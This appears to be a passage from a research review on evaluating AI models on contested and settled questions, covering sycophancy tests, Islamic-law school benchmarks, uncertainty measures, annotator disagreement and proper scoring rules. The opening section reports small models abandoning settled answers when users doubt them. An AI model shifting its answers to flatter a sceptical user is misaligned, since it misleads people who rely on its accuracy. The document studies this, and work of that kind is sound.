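
### Standing firm on settled science

A model should not change its answer to a settled question because the user doubts it. Small models often did so when Koneru and colleagues had a user claim that leading scientists preferred a different confidence grade. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested milder pressure, in which the user only expresses doubt about climate change, vaccines or evolution.

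Cheon tested three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). Some prompts asked about an established fact, such as whether humans have caused most of the warming since 1950. Others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon varied the user's attitude from neutral to strongly sceptical, then counted phrases in the replies that asserted the consensus, hedged, or treated both sides as comparable.

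None of the models retreated from the consensus on climate change when users were sceptical. Llama became more assertive, using consensus phrases nearly three times as often with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones, but its hedging didn't change. Qwen's rate of consensus phrases rose by about half as much, and Mistral's stayed the same. Another model compared pairs of Llama's replies and judged the reply to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

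Llama's answer to a sceptic isn't obviously better calibrated than its usual answer. The evidence for climate change doesn't depend on who is asking, so the model's confidence should stay the same. But a sceptic may need to hear more about what scientists agree on and why. Counting phrases can't distinguish a model that has become more certain from one that is explaining the consensus to someone who doubts it.

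A model that was firm on one subject was not always firm on another. When answering a sceptic, Llama used more consensus phrases to rebut climate myths but slightly fewer to rebut vaccine myths. Cheon considers the drop on vaccines the most important result because bad vaccine advice can hurt people. But the drop is small, and a model can rebut a vaccine myth by explaining how vaccines work without mentioning a consensus.

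Longer conversations exposed other weaknesses. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama became less assertive about established facts and more assertive against myths, so its average assertiveness barely changed. Qwen became less assertive overall. Mistral, which had ignored scepticism in single replies, became more assertive.

Cheon also tested whether the user's scepticism was detectable inside each model. A simple classifier using the models' activations distinguished neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones every time in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time in Mistral. Cheon argues that Mistral seems robust only because it barely registers the user's doubt. This would explain why Mistral stays steady in single replies, but it clearly registered something over five turns.

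All the questions in this test have settled answers, so a model that repeated its opening position on every subject would look ideal. Taking a side on a contested question is just as serious an error as abandoning a settled answer. If a user says that the minimum wage obviously destroys jobs, a good model should neither agree nor insist on the reverse. A complete test would have the same sceptical user challenge the model on both kinds of question.

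### Choosing a school of law

Islamic law offers an unusually clear test of whether models report division on contested questions, because its schools publish their different rulings and recognise each other's as valid. If a model fails to report the division, unclear expert opinion doesn't explain the failure.

In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) wrote 800 multiple-choice questions in Arabic on which the four main Sunni schools differ, and tested 26 models on them. Each of the four options is the correct ruling in one school, and the question doesn't mention a school, so the option a model picks shows which school it defaults to.

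Gemini 3 Flash chose each school about equally often. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and models designed for Arabic chose the Hanafi one 32–33% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Hanafi preference comes from training data from the Gulf, but that seems unlikely because other schools predominate in most Gulf states.

The paper's statistics are also puzzling. Abdelaal and colleagues state that only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a significant preference after they corrected for testing 26 models. But with 800 questions, chance alone would almost never produce a share of 35.6%, and GPT-5.1 should have passed their threshold easily.

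An even division between schools gets the best score, but it isn't ideal for a single user. A model that picked a school at random for each question would score perfectly while giving a Maliki user the wrong school's ruling three times in four. Someone who followed its advice would end up with a mixture of rulings that no school endorses. The multiple-choice format rules out asking which school the user follows or giving each school's ruling by name.

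The best models seem to know enough that they could often describe the disagreement if the format allowed it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.1% on 3,200 other questions about Islamic law, each with one correct answer, and many of these questions name a school and ask for its ruling. However, recognising a ruling among four options is easier than recalling it.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested open-ended answers instead. It used 120 questions, with each of the four schools' answers, in English and Arabic. One question is about holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that the law prescribes this prayer, but the Hanafi and Maliki schools disagree.

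Each prompt named a school, so the model had to give that school's position. GPT-4o was the most accurate of six models, and all six did worse in Arabic than in English, including the two built for Arabic.

On a tenth of the questions, the researchers also told the models to answer "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, and warned that a mistake could send them to jail. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Fanar, an Arabic model, were better than GPT-4o at declining instead of giving a wrong answer.

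Abstaining is a good response when a user asks for the Maliki ruling on funeral prayers and the model doesn't know it. If the user asks about the prayer without naming a school, abstaining is a poor response, because the schools' positions are known and the model could list them. A developer who rewarded "I don't know" on every contested question would teach the model to withhold information users need.

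Gürdal and Torul tested whether models favour one school of economic thought. Most models voted with economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favour free markets, slightly more often than with economists at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. But when the researchers compared the models' reasoning with Claude's imitations of three economists, nearly every model leaned away from the free-market one. The differences in voting were at most a few percentage points, so the study doesn't establish that models favour one school.

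### Why uncertainty measures misread these cases

Developers could try to detect contested questions automatically by measuring how often a model's repeated answers agree. Agreement measures confidence reasonably well if each question has one right answer, because a model repeats an answer it has learned and otherwise tends to give a different one each time.

The method fails when a question has several right answers. A model asked to name someone who won the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics may say Martin Perl in one reply and Frederick Reines in the next. Both men won, but the disagreement looks like a lack of knowledge.

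Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured this on 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. Accuracy rose with the number of right answers, because the model only needed to find one of them. Most measures of confidence fell. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Right answers | Accuracy | Agreement among repeated answers | Stated confidence |
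|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% |
| Two | 55.4% | 48.9% | 94.7% |
| Four | 59.9% | 40.2% | 93.1% |
| Six | 61.7% | 35.9% | 92.3% |

The model's confidence as measured by agreement goes from slightly too high to 26 percentage points too low, while its stated confidence hardly changes and is far too high throughout. Agreement fell more for this model than for Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell by about 6 points. Wang and colleagues think this is because larger models know more of the right answers and so switch between them more. If they are right, a model that knows more right answers gets a lower agreement score.

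Measures based on a model's word probabilities fail for a related reason. Goloburda and colleagues point out that if a question has four equally good answers, even a perfectly informed model can give each only a 25% probability.

Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. Asked "Who won the championship in 2024?", a model should ask which championship. The models that Goloburda and colleagues tested almost never asked for clarification and instead answered one reading of the question, often the same way each time. As a result, uncertainty was lower by most measures on these questions than on clear questions that the model got wrong.

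Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, propose measuring ambiguity without looking at answers. A model lists possible clarifications of the question, and the method groups those that mean the same thing. If many distinct readings remain, the question is ambiguous. This also catches questions whose different readings share an answer. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to height measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip of the spire, and the same building might be tallest by both measures.

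The best version of their detector separated ambiguous inputs from clear ones with an AUROC of 63.3, compared with 60.9 for the best method based on answers and 50 for guessing. The improvement is small and the detector is still weak, but it needed far less computation.

Contested questions can mislead an agreement score in either direction, depending on what the model does:

| Situation | Repeated answers | What an agreement score suggests | What the user should hear |
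|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Differ, mostly wrong | Low confidence, correctly | "I don't know" |
| Several answers are right | Differ, mostly right | Low confidence, wrongly | Any right answer, stated firmly |
| The question is ambiguous | Often the same | High confidence, wrongly | A request to clarify |
| Experts disagree, and the model always takes one side | The same | High confidence, wrongly | A description of the dispute |
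| Experts disagree, and the model switches sides | Differ | Low confidence, as if it knew nothing | A description of the dispute |

Fixing the measure for one row can make it worse for another. Wang and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of the different answers a model gives, which improved their results on questions with several right answers. Adding works there because the answers are compatible. Perl and Reines, for example, can both have won. But if half of a model's answers are that the minimum wage reduces employment and half are that it doesn't, the total is close to 100%, and the model would appear certain even though its answers contradict each other.

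An evaluator needs to check whether a model's different answers can all be true before combining them. If they can't, the evaluator should check whether they answer the same question. Two replies about the minimum wage may conflict only because one assumes a small increase and the other a large one. Nahum and colleagues' method could list such readings of the question, and the evaluator could then ask what economists think about each. If economists still disagree about a single, fully specified reading, the question is contested, and sampling the model more will not settle it.

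## How should disagreement among expert annotators be recorded?

To check whether a model describes a dispute correctly, an evaluator needs a record of how experts answered and why they differed. Many datasets keep only the winning label, and some keep the votes. Neither the label nor the votes show whether the experts in the minority made a mistake, misread the question or had good reasons to disagree.

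### Why experts give different labels

Suppose several radiologists look at the same chest X-ray and say whether the patient's heart is enlarged. They could disagree for at least five reasons:

| Cause | Example | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired radiologist ticks the wrong box | Correct the label |
| Unclear question | The image is blurred, or nobody has defined "enlarged" | Take a new image or rewrite the question |
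| Different evidence | One radiologist has seen the patient's earlier scans | Show everyone the same evidence and ask again |
| Different thresholds | The heart takes up 52% of the chest's width; one radiologist calls anything over 50% enlarged, another waits for 55% | Record the measurement and both thresholds |
| Different schools or values | They agree on the size but not on whether it justifies another scan | Record each position with its reason |

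A single split among annotators can have several causes. If ten radiologists split seven to three, one of the three may have ticked the wrong box while the other two hold a considered view.

An evaluator can separate the causes of disagreement by asking for more than a label. If a radiologist labels the same X-ray differently weeks later, at least one of the labels was probably a slip or a guess. Written reasons can show that two radiologists used different thresholds or noticed different things. The radiologists can also judge all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who wrote them. If someone rejects their own earlier label, it was probably an error. If radiologists accept the reasoning behind a label they didn't choose, the question may have more than one defensible answer.

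Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn this approach into a statistical model, using ideas from survey research and psychological testing. They write the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* as

Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

where

- μ_j is the meaning of the item that annotators share
- δ_ij is this annotator's own stable reading of the item
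- β_j is how difficult the item is for everyone
- ρ_i is the annotator's habits across all items, such as strictness or a lack of expertise
- σ_ijt is passing conditions, such as tiredness.

The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" has a high β because anyone might wonder whether the bird or the cage can talk. If δ is zero for every annotator, the item has one correct label and all the disagreement is noise. If δ is large, a majority label records only one of the readings.

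Estimating these quantities requires repeated judgements, which few datasets have. Chew and colleagues used VariErr, a 2024 dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues. Four annotators labelled 500 of ChaosNLI's sentence pairs and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, according to the model's estimates, but the rate varied widely among the four annotators. They were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous pairs than on clear ones, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the main source of disagreement there.

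The researchers also modelled the chance that one annotator would approve another's label. The table converts their estimates into probabilities. In each row after the first, one factor is one standard deviation worse than typical and the others are at a typical level.

| Change | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| A less reliable labeller | 89% |
| A labeller and judge who see things differently | 86% |
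| A harder sentence pair | 78% |
| A stricter judge | 76% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that each annotator had a stable reading of their own, so several individual truths describe VariErr better than one shared truth. Their numbers don't support this very well. By their own test, individual truths should make the variance between labellers, and between pairings of labeller and judge, much larger than the variance between items. But the variance was 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairings, compared with 0.94 for items. A single shared truth doesn't fit either, because judges differed in strictness (1.16) even more than items differed in difficulty. A more natural reading is that some items were hard for everyone and some annotators had a higher threshold for accepting a label.

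With only four annotators, the estimates of how much people differ are also very rough. And as the paper acknowledges, two annotators who consistently agree may share a bad shortcut or the same training, so their agreement doesn't prove that they represent a legitimate school of thought.

Still, the design suits expert questions because it can catch slips that a vote count would record as dissent. The number of judgements grows quickly, however. If ten experts each judge all ten labels for an item, they make 100 judgements, so an evaluator might reserve this step for items whose first-round labels are split.

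### How many experts does a label need?

Small panels often miss a dispute. Suppose 80% of the experts in a field accept a claim and 20% reject it. If a researcher picks five of them at random, the chance that all five accept the claim is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. About a third of such claims would enter the dataset looking certain, and a model that correctly reported the dispute would lose marks on them.

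| Experts on the panel | Chance that all accept an 80–20 claim |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

The damage from this depends on how common disputes are. If half the claims in a dataset have 99% support among experts and half have 80%, panels of five will vote unanimously for about 95% of the first group and 33% of the second. About a quarter of the claims that look certain would then be ones that a fifth of the field rejects.

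A unanimous vote of five experts is weak evidence of consensus across the field. Even if only 55% of experts accept a claim, five chosen at random will all accept it 5% of the time. To rule out an 80–20 split at the same 5% threshold, a researcher would need 14 experts who all agree.

When a panel does split, the size of the split is uncertain too. The standard error of a vote share is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

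where p is the true share and n is the number of experts. For a field that divides 60 to 40, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five annotators and 7 points with 50. A panel of five has a 32% chance of giving the majority to the less popular view, compared with about 6% for a panel of 50. Even 50 experts can't reliably distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one.

These figures apply when the researcher samples experts independently from the whole field. A panel drawn heavily from a few universities, as the Clark Center's panels are, is more likely to show a false consensus.

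Expert time is expensive, so the right panel size depends on what the researcher wants to know. Two experts per claim are enough to estimate how contested a whole dataset is, because their rate of disagreement can be averaged over many claims. On a claim with an 80–20 split, for example, two random experts disagree 32% of the time. Finding out which claims are contested takes many experts per claim. One compromise is to start with five experts for every claim, then add more for the claims that split them and for a random sample of the unanimous ones. The sample lets the researcher estimate how many disputes the first five experts missed.

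### What to keep from the votes

The simplest option is to keep the majority label, which works well for removing random mistakes. If five annotators each have a 20% chance of getting a factual question wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But when experts are split 80–20 on a disputed question, keeping only the majority label discards the view held by a fifth of them.

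This loss can change which model appears to be best. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the outputs of four image-recognition networks and ranked them on medical images. When they used the annotators' vote shares instead of majority labels, the top-ranked model changed on several tasks. Rankings based on vote shares were also more stable when the researchers resampled the annotations. They acknowledge that it isn't yet clear whether the new winners would be better for patients. Comparing the two sets of rankings requires the individual labels, which they urge dataset creators to publish where privacy rules allow.

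#### Adjudication

In many medical datasets, another expert settles disagreements, and that expert's decision becomes the label. This works well if the adjudicator has information the first annotators lacked, such as a biopsy result or both sides' written reasons. It also works when the disagreement comes from an obvious slip by an annotator.

An adjudicator who has no new information only adds another vote. If experts are split 60–40 on an answer, an adjudicator chosen at random will pick the minority answer 40% of the time, and the dataset will record that answer as settled. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the adjudicator's label as one more opinion. If two doctors disagree and a third breaks the tie, the record should show two votes to one.

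#### Weighting annotators by reliability

Some annotators are better than others, and a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 tries to take this into account without an answer key. It works in a loop:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each annotator confuses one label with another, treating those guesses as the truth.
3. Use these error rates to calculate how probable each label is for each item.
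4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

One good annotator can outweigh several mediocre ones. Suppose three annotators who are right 70% of the time say "yes" and one who is right 95% of the time says "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, each "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, so the three together favour "yes" by 12.7 to 1. The "no" favours "no" by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 to 1. The method therefore gives "no" a probability of 60%.

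Weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy is useful when disagreement comes from carelessness or lack of skill, but it gives misleading results when experts belong to different schools. The basic method assumes that every item has one true label. Suppose seven of ten annotators belong to one school and three to another, and the two schools disagree on half of the items. Starting from the majority vote, the method estimates that the three are right half of the time. If the question has two possible answers, their votes then get no weight, and the seven are rated almost always right. The method therefore assigns near certainty to the larger school's answer on exactly the items that are contested.

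Measuring experts' reliability by how often they agree with each other can penalize a well-informed dissenter. An expert who has read a new trial that colleagues haven't seen will keep disagreeing with them and look unreliable. Including some questions with known answers helps, because the researcher can then measure reliability by accuracy on those questions.

#### The full distribution

Keeping every vote is the safest choice, because an evaluator can calculate a majority label from the votes but can't recover the votes from the label. However, the share of votes for each answer is noisy when the panel is small, includes accidental errors as well as real opinions, and depends on whom the researcher recruited.

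They also aren't probabilities that a diagnosis is correct. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) compared dermatologists' diagnoses with labels that mostly came from laboratory tests on tissue. The researchers trained five types of neural network on close-up photographs of skin lesions and found 823 images that every network got wrong. They would have expected no more than about three if the networks' errors had been unrelated. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network got right.

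| | Easy images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Majority diagnosis matches the label | 66.2% | 29.6% |
| Agreement among dermatologists (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The dermatologists agreed less on the difficult images, so their disagreement was a useful warning. But their votes were not reliable as odds of each disease. Among the difficult images were 14 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, for which the dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis, and the majority was wrong in all 14 cases.

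These results exaggerate how often dermatologists err, since the researchers chose images that every network had already misclassified. Some labels may also be wrong. Pathologists who examine tissue disagree too, and Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases in which the pathologists' agreement was only about 0.5 on a similar scale.

Poor image quality explains part of the disagreement. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because the images were blurred or otherwise poor, and such images were more common in the difficult group. A new photograph might resolve those cases, so a dataset should mark them as unclear rather than disputed.

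#### Separate labels for each school

If the experts follow different schools, the dataset can store one answer for each. A user can then get the right answer for their school, and an evaluator can check whether a model's answers reflect the differences between schools. But someone has to decide what counts as a school and who belongs to it. This is easier in Islamic law, which has long-established schools, than among economists who disagree about the minimum wage, who have no formal groups. Dividing a panel by school also leaves fewer experts in each group.

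*SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests models on Arabic finance, shows what can happen without these labels. Part of it uses fatwas, which are rulings by Muslim scholars in reply to questions. The researchers collected fatwas from 13 websites and had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn 2,000 of them into multiple-choice questions. Each question has one correct answer, taken from the source fatwa, and three wrong answers that reflect common misconceptions.

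The researchers removed the scholars' names from the text, and a model has to answer without seeing the fatwa. If a scholar of one school forbids a transaction that another school allows, a model that gives the second school's ruling is marked wrong. The annotators had guidelines to reject questions that mixed schools in a confusing way, but these don't exclude a clear question whose answer depends on the school. Two annotators agreed closely (0.89, where 1 is perfect) when they checked whether each question matched its fatwa, but their agreement doesn't show whether other scholars accept the ruling.

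SAHM's answer key favours some schools over others whenever a ruling is disputed, although Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge that interpretations differ and say the test isn't meant to judge between schools. The key may also lean towards the rulings favoured in Saudi Arabia, where eight of the 13 websites are based. It's hard to tell how much this matters, because Claude Opus 4.5 chose the expected answer 91.75% of the time, which could mean either that disputed rulings are rare in the test or that the model has learned which answers these websites tend to give. Recording the school behind each fatwa and naming it in the question would remove most of the problem.

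#### Abstentions and minority views

An abstention is as ambiguous as an "uncertain" vote in the Clark Center's polls, and it may also mean that the question is outside the expert's field. Researchers often discard abstentions without asking why the expert abstained. Suppose four experts say yes, one says no and five abstain because they think nobody knows. If researchers drop the abstentions, the dataset shows 80% support for a claim that only 40% of the panel accepted.

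Cino and colleagues left out cases without a majority diagnosis and answers of "Other", which the dermatologists could choose when unsure. To prevent ties, the most senior dermatologist diagnosed the images twice. These choices simplify the analysis, but the accuracy figures cover only 152 of the 190 difficult images, and many of the missing ones were probably among the most doubtful. A better record would treat "can't tell" as an answer and ask for the reason.

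Experts can also express doubt without abstaining. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024), each dermatologist could list several possible diagnoses and rate their confidence in each from 1 to 5. The researchers ranked each list by confidence and gave lower-ranked diagnoses less weight, with a second choice counting half as much as a first. If three dermatologists have different first choices but all put eczema second, eczema can rank first overall, whereas recording only their first choices would show only that they disagreed.

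Minority views are the hardest case, because a single dissenter among ten experts may have made a mistake, hold a fringe belief, or be the only one who has read the latest trial. The votes alone can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator could send the dissenter's reason to the other nine and ask whether it is sound, even if they still disagree with the conclusion. If several accept the reason, the evaluator should record the minority view and the reason for it in the dataset. If all nine point to the same mistake, the evaluator should record a consensus and keep the dissent on file.

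This test can fail, since a whole field can wrongly dismiss a good argument, as geologists did with continental drift. But it is better than a fixed cut-off, such as 20% of the votes, which would exclude a lone expert with strong new evidence and include a popular misunderstanding.

### Why weak models look good when experts disagree

Elangovan and colleagues use a coin-toss model to explain how disagreement affects test scores. Suppose five radiologists label an X-ray, and the majority label becomes the answer key. If they split three to two, the model gives a sixth radiologist a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a fair coin has a 50% chance, so the expert should outscore the coin by only 10 percentage points. If all five agree, the expert should score close to 100%, and the coin still scores 50%.

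The expert's expected accuracy is the share of annotators who chose the majority label. Its standard error has the same formula as for a vote share, with n now the number of X-rays. On 100 X-rays that all split three to two, the expert would score about 60%, with a standard error of about 5 points, and would have almost no chance of reaching 80%. So a low score doesn't show that an expert is bad, and a model that matches it isn't necessarily good.

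The researchers tested this on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. Five radiologists had set the answer key for each X-ray, and three others had labelled the same images. The researchers compared those three with GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini. These are the results for spotting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers:

| Agreement among the five | X-rays | Accuracy of the other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 | Gap (points) |
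|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| Four of five | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 |
| All five | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 |

Gemini 3 looked nearly as good as a radiologist on images where the experts were divided, but much worse where they agreed. Comparisons between AI models also depended on how much the experts agreed. Gemini 2.5 appeared at least as good as Gemini 3 on the images with the least agreement, but Gemini 3 was better on the unanimous ones.

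Some of the paper's other examples are less convincing. For enlarged hearts, it reports that Gemini 3's F1 score trailed the radiologists' by only 2 points overall but by 35 points on unanimous images. F1 combines the share of real cases that a reader finds with the share of their positive answers that are right. Only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could produce most of that 35-point gap. In accuracy, the gap was 7 points on unanimous images and 6 points overall.

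The researchers also analysed about 200,000 breast scans. They had no independent doctor to compare with the AI system, so they drew a simulated doctor's answers from the same votes that set the answer key. When the votes on a scan were unanimous, the simulated doctor was therefore always correct, which makes the AI system's deficit look larger than it would against a real doctor.

Larger samples from a different kind of data support the main result. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, four language models scored between 50% and 61% when three of five annotators agreed and between 69% and 89% when all five did. The gap between the best and worst models was 11 points on the divided pairs and 20 on the unanimous ones.

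The coin-toss model is only approximate, partly because a panel of five gives a noisy estimate of the field's opinion. On X-rays with unanimous labels, the three other radiologists matched the key 95% of the time on average across the nine findings, but they would have matched it every time if a unanimous panel always meant a unanimous field. For support devices, they matched a four-to-one majority 90% of the time, more than the predicted 80%. Most images in that group were easy, so a lone dissenter may often have made a mistake that other radiologists didn't repeat.

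#### Skin conditions

Rikhye and colleagues found a similar pattern in dermatology. Panels of three dermatologists set the reference diagnosis for each of about 2,300 cases, choosing from 419 conditions. The researchers then counted how often an AI model included this diagnosis among its top three, and did the same for a dermatologist at Stanford who wasn't on the panel. They reported results for clinic photographs separately from results for photographs that patients took themselves.

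| Panel's first choices | AI, clinic photos | Dermatologist, clinic photos | AI, patient photos | Dermatologist, patient photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 81.6% | 91.5% | 72.2% | 94.9% |
| Two agree | 74.6% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 87.3% |
| None agree | 63.0% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 72.9% |

On clinic photographs, the dermatologist's 10-point lead disappeared when even one panel member disagreed. On patients' photographs, it fell from 23 points to about 11. Low agreement therefore narrows the gap between experts and models by different amounts in different settings.

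The experts did much better than guessing even when they disagreed. When no two panel members had the same first choice, the dermatologists' three picks still included the right condition at least 61.6% of the time, whereas three random picks from the 419 conditions would include it less than 1% of the time. The coin-toss comparison is most worrying for yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time.

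Ignoring disagreement can also inflate a model's score. Elangovan and colleagues cite *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, in which Stutz and colleagues (2025) found that evaluations that ignore uncertainty in the labels overestimate how well models perform. For example, a model might match a diagnosis that another panel would have rejected, and the test would count the match as a definite success.

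#### Reporting results by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for each level of agreement whenever experts score poorly. They suggest being suspicious of any overall score below 80% on a yes-or-no task. The report should also give the number of annotators per item and the number of items at each level, so readers can see when a result is based on only a few cases.

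A record of expert disagreement should also include the share of positive cases, because rare findings produce low F1 scores even for experts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease, and a radiologist agrees with the answer key on 90% of both the diseased and the healthy cases. The radiologist will find nine of the ten diseased cases but also flag 99 healthy patients, so only 8% of the positive answers will be right.

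Rikhye and colleagues give the kind of breakdown that Elangovan and colleagues ask for, and anyone with the individual labels can produce one. A test of calibration should keep the items on which experts disagree, even though they are poor at separating strong models from weak ones, because dropping them would remove the contested questions. Those questions need a score other than accuracy against a majority label.

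## How should an answer be scored against a grade or a split of opinion?

Suppose 60 of 100 economists accept a claim and 40 reject it. A model that reports exactly 60% will look badly calibrated against the majority label, although no report could be more accurate. Baan and colleagues argue that calibrating a model to a majority label is ill-founded when people genuinely disagree. In their view, a model that reports the annotators' exact shares should count as perfectly calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority label penalizes such a model, which can reduce its error only by misreporting what the annotators think.

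The argument holds only if the disagreement is real. If the 40 economists had all misread the question, the majority label would be right and a model at 60% would be underconfident. An evaluator should correct mistaken votes and unclear questions before scoring answers against the votes.

### Comparing the model with the whole vote

Baan and colleagues propose three measures to replace ECE. Each compares the model's probabilities for an item with the annotators' votes on that item:

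- **Distribution:** half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.
- **Entropy:** the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the votes. A negative result means that the model is more decided than the annotators.
- **Ranking:** the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order of popularity as the annotators do.

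The table applies them to a claim that 60% of experts agree with and 10% disagree with, while 30% are uncertain.

| Model's forecast (agree, uncertain, disagree) | Distribution error | Entropy error (bits) | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 95%, 4%, 1% | 0.35 | −0.97 | Yes |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.20 | +0.19 | No |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.50 | 0 | No |

The last forecast puts the majority on the wrong label but has a perfect entropy score, because entropy ignores which label has which share. The second forecast ranks the labels correctly but does not reflect the doubts of 40% of the experts. The distribution error penalizes both mistakes, so it is the best of the three for comparing models. The entropy error is still useful because it shows whether a model is too certain or not certain enough.

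On ChaosNLI, RoBERTa's average distribution error was 0.26, and it ranked the three labels correctly for 62% of the sentence pairs. As a benchmark, Baan and colleagues took 20 of the 100 human votes on each pair and used the share each label received as a forecast. RoBERTa made large errors much more often than this human forecast did. The comparison slightly favors the human forecast, because its 20 votes were among the 100 used for scoring. Still, every test of this kind needs a similar benchmark, because readers can't tell whether an error of 0.26 is good without one.

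### Drawing labels from the annotators

Tao and colleagues calculate ECE on "true labels", each drawn at random from the annotators' votes. They use 15 confidence groups and average the results over 100 draws. If experts split 60–40 on every claim in a large test, a model that always gives the majority answer 60% confidence will have an error close to 0, and one that always gives it 95% will have an error of 0.35. Against majority labels, the two models' errors would be 0.40 and 0.05.

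Tao and colleagues defend this version of ECE as a measure of the overconfidence someone would notice if they checked the model's answers against one randomly chosen annotator. That is useful to know, but the measure averages over groups of items, so errors on individual claims can cancel out. Suppose experts are unanimous on half the claims and split 60–40 on the rest, and a model reports 80% for all of them. The model is wrong by 20 points on every claim, yet its ECE will be close to 0, while Baan and colleagues' distribution error would be 0.20.

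Even a perfect model won't score exactly 0. With 100 claims that all split 60–40, chance variation in the draws gives it an average ECE of about 0.04. Averaging ECE over repeated draws doesn't remove this, because ECE counts gaps in either direction as errors. Tao and colleagues also report scores that compare the model's probabilities with the annotators' shares item by item, and those scores are a better basis for ranking models.

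### Why the best report equals the experts' share

The Brier score for a yes-or-no claim is the squared difference between the reported probability and the answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. (*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes this as the usual convention in recent work, but some older papers reverse the sign.)

For the claim that splits economists 60–40, an evaluator can score a model's stated confidence against the majority label or against each expert's answer. In the second case, a confidence of 95% has a squared error of 0.05² for each of the 60 experts who say yes and 0.95² for each of the 40 who say no.

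| Report | Error against the majority label | Average error over the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.3625 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The order reverses. Against the majority label, 95% looks far better than 60%, but averaged over the experts it is clearly worse.

This works for any split. If a share p of experts say yes and the model reports r, its average error is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

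The second term on the right, p(1 − p), depends only on the experts, so the model can't change it. The first term is 0 when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the model scores best by reporting the experts' exact share. For the report of 95%, the first term is 0.35², or 0.1225, and adding the second term, 0.24, gives 0.3625.

A score with this property is *strictly proper*. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define such a score as one whose expected value is best only if forecasters report what they believe. They show that the same result holds for any number of labels, in which case the model's excess error is the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the true shares.

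The term p(1 − p) also makes scores from different subjects hard to compare. The lowest possible error is 0.24 on a claim that splits experts 60–40 and about 0.01 on one that 99% of them accept. A model could score much worse on economics than on climate science even if it described expert opinion in both perfectly. An evaluator should subtract this minimum error or compare models only on the same claims.

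Some familiar scores lack this property. Accuracy treats reports of 60% and 95% alike, because both make "yes" the more likely answer. Absolute error is worse because it encourages exaggeration. Averaged over the 100 economists, the absolute error is 0.48 for a report of 60%, 0.41 for 95% and 0.40 for 100%. A presentation from ECMWF (2007), the European weather-forecasting centre, lists linear error as improper and dates the main proofs to around 1970.

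The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the expert's answer, is also strictly proper. But if a model reports 100% and a single expert dissents, even by accidentally ticking the wrong box, the penalty is infinite and so is the model's average over the whole test. The Brier score for a yes-or-no claim never exceeds 1, so it is safer when the record of votes may contain errors.

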